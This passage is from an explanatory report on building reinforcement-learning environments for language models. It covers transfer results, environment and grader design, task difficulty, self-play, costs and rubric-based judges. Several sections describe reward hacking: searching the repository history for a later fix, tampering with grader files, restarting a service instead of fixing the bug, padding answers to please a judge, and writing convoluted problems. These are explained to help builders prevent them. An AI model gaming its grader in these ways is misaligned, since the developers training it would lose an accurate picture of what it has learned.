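Researchers who train language models use "environment scaling" to mean several practices. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding new tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. A model that has made 10,000 purchases in one online shop may fail in another with different menus and commands. Ngo's question is mainly about worlds with different rules, which most tests of trained agents leave out.

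Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this directly by training a model with 7 billion weights in one environment at a time and measuring its performance in four others. The five environments were an online shop, question answering with a search engine, crafting items in a text version of Minecraft, household chores, and moving around a simple grid. The table gives the gains in points out of 100.

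| Environment used for training | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| Search | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| Crafting | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| Household chores | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| Grid | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7-billion-weight model gained 41 points where it had trained and 3.4 points in other environments. A 3-billion-weight version gained 3.3 points in other environments, so more than doubling the model's size made almost no difference to transfer. The model transferred much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

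Transfer was strongest when two environments required similar habits. Training with the search engine raised the shopping score by 18.5 points. The untrained model tended to paste its whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the important details.

Some habits learned in one environment hurt performance in another. The grid environment lists the available actions at every step, but the shop doesn't. After training on the grid, the model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, and Xi and colleagues think it had come to depend on the list. Training on the grid also lowered the shopping score of a model that had already learned crafting. Adding environments to a collection can therefore make a model worse at some tasks.

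Xi and colleagues' results are more encouraging for developers who plan to cover every field directly. A model that learned shopping and then crafting kept almost all of its shopping skill, scoring 86.3 instead of 86.5. It scored 82.5 at crafting, slightly higher than the 80.9 scored by a model trained only on crafting. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them, although the model sometimes lost some of its skill at search and household chores.

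Five environments are too few to show what hundreds could do. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 by hand, each a program that generates unlimited problems of one type and checks the answers. The types include sudoku, sorting, integration and finding routes through networks. They set aside 50 types for testing and trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. All four models scored higher on the 50 unseen types with each larger collection.

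This experiment separates variety from quantity, because a single environment could already produce as many problems as the researchers wanted. The extra types must have helped by doing something other than supplying more problems, probably by making methods specific to one puzzle less useful. But the 50 test types were quite similar to the training types, because the same team had written all of them as self-contained problems with answers that a program could check.

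The six outside reasoning tests, which cover mathematics, programming and logic, are better evidence of transfer. Training on all 400 environments produced the 3.37-point gain on these tests described earlier. Zeng and colleagues designed the environments to exercise reasoning rather than to copy real work, so the gain shows that artificial practice can help with other tasks. But the gain is small compared with what a model would need to surpass experts across many fields.

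The same project compared varied training with training in mathematics alone. It trained one copy of another 1.5-billion-weight model on the 400 environments and a second copy on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The first copy scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better in programming, in logic and even on most of the mathematics tests, while the two copies scored about equally on the AIME competition.

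Training on mathematics can still help with quite different tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it more than doubled a model's success rate on the BoxNet puzzle. The training method probably affects how much skill transfers. Xi and colleagues cite research by Maggie Huan and others as evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing knowledge better than imitating worked examples does, and so helps it transfer skills between fields.

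Programming practice can also improve a model's mathematics. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights did better on two mathematics tests after training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems, spread over four types of environment, than after training on 25,000 real contest problems. The synthetic problems may have helped more because they were more varied, but they also differed from the contest problems in other ways.

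Adding environments may bring smaller and smaller gains. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained three small models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments, and scores on a separate tool-use test rose with each increase. They rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The later environments may have overlapped with earlier ones, but the second gain would probably have been smaller anyway, because that step added only 10 environments rather than 25.

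### The forecast of a "GPT-3 moment"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predict that transfer will become much stronger once training is large and varied enough. All three work at Mechanize, which builds environments, so they have a financial interest in the forecast.

Before GPT-3, developers usually pre-trained a model and then trained it again for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples in its input, often better than models trained for them. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the pre-GPT-3 stage, and that training on a few narrow environments produces skills that fail outside them. They expect developers to start training models on thousands of varied environments, and expect those models to adapt quickly to tasks they have never practised.

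Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would involve. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about six years of continuous work. Increasing the computing power 1,000-fold, to roughly what leading developers use for pre-training, would require about 6,000 years of tasks if the amount of training per task stayed the same. They settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, which is also about how much work went into the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Ten thousand years of continuous work equals about 11 million eight-hour tasks, more than twice as many as $1 billion would buy at the lowest price Barber and Denain's interviewees usually quoted.

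This estimate comes from a computing budget rather than measurements of transfer, so it suggests how much practice developers could give a model but not how much would make the model general. The comparison with GPT-3 is also imperfect, because people had already written about an enormous range of subjects when OpenAI collected GPT-3's training text, whereas most of the environments don't exist yet.

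Barnett and colleagues propose filling much of the gap by having models recreate existing software. They don't expect this to automate all work, because models trained this way might finish complex software projects from precise specifications but still be poor at high-level management and at planning outside software.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* disputes the related hope that much better environments will soon make AI progress faster than its existing trend. This scepticism is reasonable if developers have been improving their environments all along, because the trend would already include the benefits. Developers might then need thousands of new environments just to maintain the usual rate of progress.

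Benson-Tilsen objects more generally to forecasts of this kind. He often hears people say that AI needs only one more ingredient, such as self-play. They argue that current algorithms can learn anything from enough data, and self-play supplies unlimited data, so general AI must be close. He replies that a successful version of an idea isn't necessarily the most powerful one. AlphaZero played against a copy of itself at games with fixed rules. The self-play in evolution and in children's lives is much richer, and he doubts that researchers are close to reproducing it.

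His reply also applies to training on many environments. Puzzles, simulated shops and copied software provide varied experience, and the experiments above show that variety helps. But they may lack whatever in human experience led to science. Researchers could investigate this by training models on hundreds and then thousands of environments, and testing them in worlds that other teams had built with different rules. If the gains kept growing, Mechanize's forecast would become much more credible. If they levelled off, developers would have to build separate environments for most of the missing skills.

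## How an environment is built to produce a skill

When practice transfers less, developers need more environments, and progress depends more on how hard good ones are to build. A careless design can waste computing power or, worse, teach something the builders didn't intend, because training strengthens whatever raises the score.

### Building one environment

Suppose developers want a model to learn to repair failing web services. They create an imaginary online shop, with a program that handles customers' requests and a database that stores their orders. The program opens a database connection for each request, but a bug leaves one connection in ten open. The database allows 100 open connections, so at one request per second, the shop works for about 17 minutes before it starts returning errors. Restarting the program closes every connection, which stops the errors for about another 17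 minutes. A lasting repair requires changing the code so that it always closes its connections.

The starting state often comes as a container, a package of files and software that lets every attempt begin from identical conditions. Builders have to check what else is inside, because code repositories keep a record of changes. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warns that a model may cheat by opening a later version in which someone has already fixed the bug. Practicing there would teach the model to search the record instead of diagnosing the fault. The shop can also be too simple. If all its code is in one short file, the model never has to work out which part of a system is failing. Another interviewee complained that many builders have an AI write a buggy imitation of a real website. A model trained on one could learn to work around faults that the real site doesn't have.

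The model's tools are a command line, an editor, the shop's error log and a command that restarts the program. Without the log, the model could only guess, and training would reinforce lucky guesses. If the tools also let it change the grader's files, training could reward tampering. Internet access makes the work more realistic, but it also lets the model look up the answer to any task based on a published bug.

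The instruction matters as much as the tools. If it is "Fix the connection leak in the order program", the model practises only the final edit, because it has already been given the diagnosis. If it is "Customers are reporting errors", the model must also find the cause. The instruction must still include anything else the grader requires. If the grader fails every repair that takes the shop offline for more than a minute, and the instruction omits this rule, the model may learn to avoid restarts even where they are harmless.

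One broken shop isn't enough, because the model could memorise the repair. A program could combine ten faults, five shops and four patterns of customer traffic to produce 200 variants. The faults should vary, because if all ten were connection leaks, the model would learn to look for a leak before reading the log. A few variants should be false alarms, since a model that always finds a fault learns to always change something. Builders can also keep two of the ten faults out of training. If the model repairs those too, it has probably learned to diagnose faults rather than just recognise the other eight.

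Attempts need a time limit. If it is five minutes, the model may be able to restart the program but not find the bug. It then learns to restart everything if the grader is weak, or always fails and learns nothing if the grader is strict. A very long limit wastes computing power and lets the model try changes at random until the errors stop. When Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write formal proofs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, they penalized attempts that used more than 80% of the available text length, with a larger penalty for longer attempts. They also gave no credit for proofs that used one particular command, because the model often got stuck in endless loops with it.

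The last part is the grader. Suppose the first version sends ordinary traffic for five minutes and checks for errors. A restart passes without fixing the bug, because only 30 connections leak in that time. A better version sends 2,000 requests, enough to leak about 200 connections if the bug remains. It should also place a test order and compare the stored orders with a copy from before the repair. Otherwise the model could learn to stop the errors by switching off the checkout or deleting data.

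Even this grader measures only part of an engineer's skill. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that an environment for infrastructure engineers should test whether a system survives faults, copes with growth and resists attacks. They say existing coding tools fall short in real use because their training mainly rewarded code that passed simple tests. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests, but some are much better engineered than others.

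Before training starts, the builders should test the environment with attempts of their own. Doing nothing or only restarting should fail, while the known repair and a different repair that works equally well should both pass. An engineer who hasn't seen the solution can then try the task to show that it is possible. After that, a model makes many attempts, and people read the ones that passed to check for loopholes. One founder in Barber and Denain's interviews said this checking takes "many many iterations".

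### When the grader is wrong

Occasional random grading mistakes slow training without changing what the model learns. If the grader rejects 20% of correct repairs and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, a correct repair scores 0.80 on average and an incorrect one scores 0.05. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.75, but correct repairs still score higher on average.

Consistent grading mistakes do more damage. Suppose half of the model's attempts are genuine repairs, which pass 30% of the time, and half use a shortcut that the grader wrongly accepts 90% of the time. The average score is 0.6, and on average genuine repairs score 0.3 below it and shortcuts 0.3 above it. Training therefore makes genuine repairs rarer, even though some of them worked. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require an intention to cheat, because gradient descent strengthens whatever scored well.

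Ross Taylor, a former research lead at Meta, raised reward hacking as a challenge for the whole approach in a Dataconomy article (2025). Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Hiding the tests from the model and checking results in several independent ways both help, but people still need to read successful attempts because the builders can't anticipate every shortcut.

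A reliable grader can also check the wrong thing. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. They removed the problems that the language model GPT-5 mini classified as impossible to prove because of a translation error, which left 3,323. About a third therefore seemed to be broken, even though mathematics has some of the best graders available. The true share could be higher or lower, because GPT-5 mini may have misclassified some problems. Lean can confirm that a proof fits the translated statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem.

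An impossible problem mostly wastes attempts, because they all fail. A translation error that makes a hard theorem trivial is more harmful, since it rewards the model for proving something trivial.

The same errors distort measurements, because developers also use environments as tests. If one task in ten rejects every correct answer, a model that solves everything properly scores 90%. A score of 95% would mean that the model had passed some of the broken tasks with wrong answers or had memorised the answers the grader accepts.

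### Choosing how hard the tasks should be

Even a perfect grader teaches nothing if every attempt gets the same score. For a task that the model passes with probability p, the score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Squaring 1 or 0 doesn't change it, so the average of the squared score is also p. The variance, which measures how much the scores differ, is the average square minus the square of the average:

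p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.0099.

If the model makes a group of G independent attempts at the task, the probability that they all pass or all fail, and so teach nothing, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For G = 8 and p = 0.5, the chance that all eight attempts succeed is 1/256, and the chance that all eight fail is the same, so the total chance of a wasted group is 1/128, or 0.8%. For G = 8 and p = 0.01, the chance that all eight succeed is negligible, but the chance that all eight fail is 0.99^8, or 92.3%. Out of 100 groups, about 99 would be useful in the first case and about 8 in the second. Tasks that the model almost always solves, with p = 0.99, waste as many groups as those with p = 0.01.

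| Chance of passing | Variance | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 64 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | almost none |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 92.3% | 52.6% |

Larger groups help with hard tasks but cost more.

Developers follow similar rules. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts include at least one success 73% of the time. One interviewee recommended mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks the model can't yet do become learnable as it improves. Developers might replace a task with a harder one once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and this planned change in difficulty is called a curriculum.

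A curriculum can also break one hard task into stages. Suppose repairing the shop takes five steps and the model gets each right 40% of the time, so it completes the repair on 1% of attempts. If the builders start it with the first three steps already done, it has two left and succeeds 16% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has about a 75% chance of including at least one success, compared with 8% when the model starts from the first step. Once the model has mastered those two steps, the builders can start it earlier. A curriculum works best when the tasks share skills, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommends, so that progress on the easier ones carries over to the harder ones.

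A task can maximize the variance formula and still teach the model nothing. If the task is to predict a coin flip, the model passes half the time whatever it does, so its scores vary as much as possible. A pass rate of one half is a good sign only if the task also requires a skill worth having.

### Models that write their own tasks

Keeping thousands of tasks at the right difficulty takes a lot of work because pass rates change as the model learns. Researchers have tried to automate this work by having models write their own tasks. This resembles AlphaZero's self-play, which always supplied an opponent of the right strength.

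*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to write and to solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. One kind of puzzle hides the output. Another hides the input, so if the program reverses a list and the output is 3, 2, 1, the model must find the input 1, 2, 3. In the third kind, the model sees example inputs and outputs and a short description, and must write the program. Software discards puzzles whose programs crash, use certain risky functions or give different outputs on two runs, and it also checks the model's answers.

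The model earns nothing for writing a puzzle that it solves on every attempt or on none. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus its success rate. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved four times would earn 0.5 and a puzzle solved only once would earn 0.875. The rule therefore favours puzzles much harder than those the model solves half the time, which are the ones whose scores vary most.

This raised the average score of a programming model with 7 billion weights on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Larger models improved more, with gains of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and about 13 for one with 14 billion.

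Zhao and colleagues started from models already trained on a great deal of human text and code, although they describe their method as using no external data. A related model with 7 billion weights averaged 39.8 as a base model and 46.7 after its developer trained it to follow instructions. Much of the improvement from self-play might therefore be the kind that ordinary training also provides.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further and removed the program that checks answers. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers match.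 The Solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

The most common answer may be wrong. If the Solver makes the same mistake six times out of ten, the question stays in the training set and training rewards the mistake. The method still helped at first, raising the mathematics average of a model with 4 billion weights from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds. That model's performance then dropped, and a model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline after one round.

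*R-Zero*'s penalty for similar questions compares their wording, so it may miss deeper repetition. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that questions can look different while repeating the same underlying pattern. For example, a question about two trains and one about filling a bath might lead to the same equation. A version of the method designed to avoid such repetition kept improving for five rounds.

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for much longer. Their aim was to solve as many of the 3,323 Lean theorems as possible with a 7-billion-weight model that already specialised in formal proofs. For each theorem that the Solver hasn't yet proved, a second copy, the Conjecturer, writes a related but easier one. The Solver makes eight attempts at every problem, and Lean checks them. The Conjecturer's reward has two factors:

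- The first is zero if the Solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate.
- The second is a score from a third copy, the Guide, for how relevant and how clearly stated the problem is.

Using the first factor alone can lead to reward hacking. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer began to write long, convoluted problems. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The Solver could prove many of these problems, but practicing on them did little to help it with the real ones. When they also stopped showing the Conjecturer the unsolved theorems, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

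With the Guide in place, the small model eventually proved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. The comparison is lopsided because the small model had trained on these same theorems and made 6.3 million attempts in total, including those at the practice problems. Better evidence on whether self-play teaches new abilities comes from the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning left unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of them in 8 million. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, but self-play made steady progress on these theorems from the start. Useful intermediate problems therefore seem to help a model prove some theorems that it doesn't solve through direct practice.

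The fitted curve for the full method levelled off at 67.1% of the theorems, so self-play slowed down here too. The researchers also steered the self-play by repeatedly reading the generated problems and rewriting the Guide's instructions to discourage the flaws they found. The Guide itself didn't learn, and Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest theorems would require one that does.

Other work from 2026 describes similar failures. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, discusses a study in which self-play collapsed unless developers controlled what entered the training set and tied the scores to something real. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that each round has to offer more learnable information than the last. When that information runs out, further training resembles a model imitating itself, according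 to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026).

Most of these systems generate tasks inside an environment that people built, such as Python or Lean, which can check an unlimited number of new problems. Generating a whole environment is harder. Bailey and colleagues point out that to train a robot, the Conjecturer would have to invent the goal, the simulator and the reward. For a programming task, it could write a problem together with its tests, but the Solver would then learn any mistake in the tests. The survey describes one step in this direction, Agent0, in which one copy of a model sets tasks and another solves them with software tools.

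### Copying existing software

Mechanize plans to have models recreate existing software, which would supply tasks that no model has to invent. In this method, which Barnett and colleagues call replication training, the model writes a program from a detailed specification. The grader runs that program and the original on the same inputs and checks that they behave identically.

The simplest examples are small tools that encrypt files or compute hashes (short codes derived from a file's contents). Barnett and colleagues think the approach could extend to websites, professional software and games. They hope it will teach models to read long instructions closely, notice their own earlier mistakes and keep working until a project is finished. Existing software could supply very many tasks, much as existing text supplied data for pre-training.

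Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests for this approach take a lot of engineering work, and that engineers seldom need an exact copy of existing software. A grader that accepts only fully correct programs also gives the model little guidance on a large project. If a program has 20 features and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1.2% of its attempts will pass. Giving credit for each feature would solve this, but the model might then learn to skip the hardest ones.

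Replication also limits what the grader can reward, because any difference from the original counts as an error, even an improvement. Training this way could make a model faster and more reliable than human programmers, but the model wouldn't practise deciding what to build or designing something better.

### What environments cost

The best public information on prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, but a very complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. The simulated software is a separate expense. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000, which would add $1,000 per task if spread over 300 tasks. Exclusive rights make an environment four to five times as expensive. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that AI companies outsource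 much of their website copying because it is slow and routine.

The size of the whole market is less clear. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars per quarter. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic, apparently the largest buyer, was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that this spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic was spending $50 million, fivefold growth would bring that to only $250 million, a quarter of the sum it reportedly discussed. Wing VC's estimate covers only suppliers of certain kinds of environment, though, and companies don't always spend what they discuss. Wing VC also invests in the field, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists it among the backers of one such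 supplier.

Spending has grown, though. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the training work at the data company Scale AI, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Environments still cost far less than computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

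Mechanize's founders use that imbalance to argue for more expensive tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost of training on one task as follows:

1. They expected an attempt at a difficult task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of using xAI's model Grok 4 at the time, that is $7.50.
2. A group of 64 attempts costs $480.
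3. If developers use the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400.

They argue that it makes little sense to pay $100 for a task and then spend $2,400 training on it, because a poor task wastes most of the computing power. They predicted that leading developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain later reported a range mostly below that.

In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt reasoned the same way but used lower figures. He suggested that developers could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the computing power to train on it, give or take a factor of ten. He estimated that each attempt at a hard programming task costs $0.10 to $1 and that each task is attempted 100 to 1,000 times, which gives $10 to $1,000 per task.

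A commenter, jsd, pointed Greenblatt to Mechanize's estimate and asked why it differed from his. Greenblatt replied that many training tasks are small, and that AI companies' prices to customers can easily be three times what the computing costs them. He expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for reinforcement learning, because they can buy more computer time quickly but can't expand the supply of good environments as fast. A tenth of Mechanize's $2,400 figure would be $240 per task, close to the bottom of the usual price range.

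### Whether better environments will speed up progress

Greenblatt wrote his essay mainly to dispute the hope that much better environments will soon push AI progress above its existing trend. He agrees that better environments will drive a substantial part of progress, but thinks they were already doing so in late 2024 and 2025, as part of that trend. In his view, a steady trend consists of many hard-won advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it, and progress would slow if they stopped.

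One objection is that companies had only recently begun to work seriously on environments, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort has to come from other projects that were probably almost as useful. If a company moves a team from work that would have produced 10 units of progress to building environments, which produces 11, it gains only 1 unit. He accepts that environments could be a far better use of resources than anything else, but he saw no good public evidence that they were.

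Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that companies take time to learn a new method and might need until 2026 or 2027 to do reinforcement learning well. Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google took more than two years. He also thought that AI results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed that the methods could already achieve much more than products were delivering. Greenblatt had argued in the essay that companies are always making mistakes in their largest training runs, because they keep moving to bigger ones. He estimated that even fixing mistakes that wasted three-quarters of the computing power would bring only about half a year of progress.

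Nesov's comparison is evidence that improvements will continue for a couple of years. It is weaker evidence that they will exceed the trend, because the trend already reflects companies gradually learning to use earlier methods.

Automation is the more serious challenge to Greenblatt's view. If AIs could build good environments, better models would produce better training for their successors. He expects AIs to help increasingly, with no sudden threshold. He guessed that engineers need a few days to create a new class of high-quality environments, so an AI would have to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80% reliability to do this mostly by itself. In September 2025 he thought AIs might reach that level in about three years. A reader on Redwood Research's site asked why he hadn't given automation more weight, since it could let AI systems improve themselves. Greenblatt grants that the feedback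 loop could eventually make progress faster than exponential, but had seen little sign of it.

His argument is about the speed of progress and doesn't set a limit on what environments can teach. He wrote that even the existing trend would lead within three years to AIs that complete half of the month-long professional tasks that are self-contained and easy to check.

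## Fields where success cannot be checked quickly

Greenblatt's forecast covers professional tasks that are self-contained and easy to check, but much expert work is neither. A broadly superhuman AI would have to surpass the best people not only at proving theorems but also at treating patients, running organisations and planning decades ahead. Programs cannot score most of that work, so breadth is the hardest part of the definition to meet.

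### How long a score takes to arrive

Fields differ in how soon people can tell whether an attempt succeeded, and in how precisely the result measures success. The waiting times below are rough estimates.

| Field | What shows success | Usual wait | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A program verifies every step | Seconds to minutes | The formal statement may not match the intended one |
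| Software | Tests pass, then the program works for its users | Minutes for tests, months for use | Tests miss poor design |
| Laboratory science | An experiment confirms a prediction | Days to months | Measurements vary and experiments fail |
| Medicine | Patients recover or live longer | Weeks to decades | Many patients recover anyway |
| Management | The organisation does better | Months to years | Markets and rivals also affect results |
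| Long-range strategy | Events bear out the plan | Years to decades | Each situation happens only once |

Cost rises in roughly the same order. Checking a proof costs almost nothing, while a large medical trial can cost many millions of dollars.

A long wait for scores is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, because each round of training starts from the weights that the previous round produced. Khatri and colleagues' run had 7,400 rounds. A one-minute wait in each round would add about five days to the run. A one-day wait would add 20 years, and a three-month wait would add 1,850 years. Developers could use fewer and larger rounds, but even 100 rounds with a three-month wait would take 25 years.

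The order applies to tasks as well as whole fields. A doctor can check a scan reading against a biopsy within days, while mathematicians may need decades to learn whether a new theory was worth developing.

### Where models stood in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress on checkable work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The stricter 80% horizon uses tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Ramez Naam writes in a November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

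In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one judgement task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

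Internal data from OpenAI also show uneven progress. The November 2026 update to *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

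METR's results fit the view that models do best where a program can score them. OpenAI's results fit it less well, because agents had the least success with code for running models, even though it is easier to test than most research work. These kinds of work probably also differ in length and difficulty, so ease of checking is only part of the explanation.

### How the choice of tests could mislead

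Test builders prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam argues that this selects for tidy problems and makes models look better than they are, even within computing. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from general test scores gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

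Part of that gap comes from how METR measures time. METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be only three or four times, which is still large enough to suggest that tidy tests overstate what models can do at work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR similarly warned that an index of Anthropic's progress covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement.

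Scores also can't show how far one field is ahead of another. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a 2026 forum post, argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one model is than another, because a small gain in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none.

Time horizons use a more natural unit, but have a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of rapid doublings could partly reflect models passing through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

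How good or bad a result on a judgement task is depends on what it is compared with. METR's staff, for example, found no AI-designed test useful. That result is worse if they would have found many outside researchers' designs useful than if they would have found few.

The lag in judgement could also have causes other than slow checking. AI companies have put more effort into coding because customers pay more for it, and the web contains a huge amount of finished code. If a company spent as much on training models for management as for programming, the lag might shrink. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare fields that had received similar amounts of data and effort.

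### Judges that learn what people prefer

When no program can check an answer, developers can score it with a model trained on people's preferences, as ChatGPT's developers did. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score from a model acting as judge as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + the judge's biases + random noise

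Many judges are biased towards answers that are long or flattering, or that include assurances that they are correct. Suppose a short, accurate answer has a quality of 0.70 and a padded one 0.60. If the judge adds 0.15 for length, the padded answer scores 0.75 and ranks above the short one. As with a faulty grading program, this consistent error does more harm than random noise, because training makes padding more common.

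*RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao and others that measured this effect. Training a model to raise its score from a learned judge also raised its score from a more trustworthy judge at first, but with further training the trustworthy judge's score began to fall. Developers can reduce the problem by combining several learned judges, but this doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

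### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of narrower ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria for that question. A second model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

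Suppose a patient asks about chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria:

- The answer tells the patient when to call an ambulance (essential, weight 1.0).
- It asks how long the pain has lasted (important, 0.7).
- It avoids recommending an unsafe drug (a pitfall to avoid, 0.9).
- It suggests resting (optional, 0.3).

An answer that meets all of these except the one about duration scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. In another version, which worked best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark out of ten.

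Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that gave marks out of ten without a rubric. In a separate experiment on 1,000 of these conversations, the methods gave these results:

| Source of the training score | HealthBench score |
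|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Models can therefore write rubrics about as useful as human-written ones, at least when they have a good answer to work from. Part of the gain on HealthBench may not be real, because Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge answers in training and in their main medical tests. The smaller gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is more trustworthy, since those questions have fixed answers.

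The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which training on a mixture of problems a program can check and open questions scored with rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

### How training exploits a rubric

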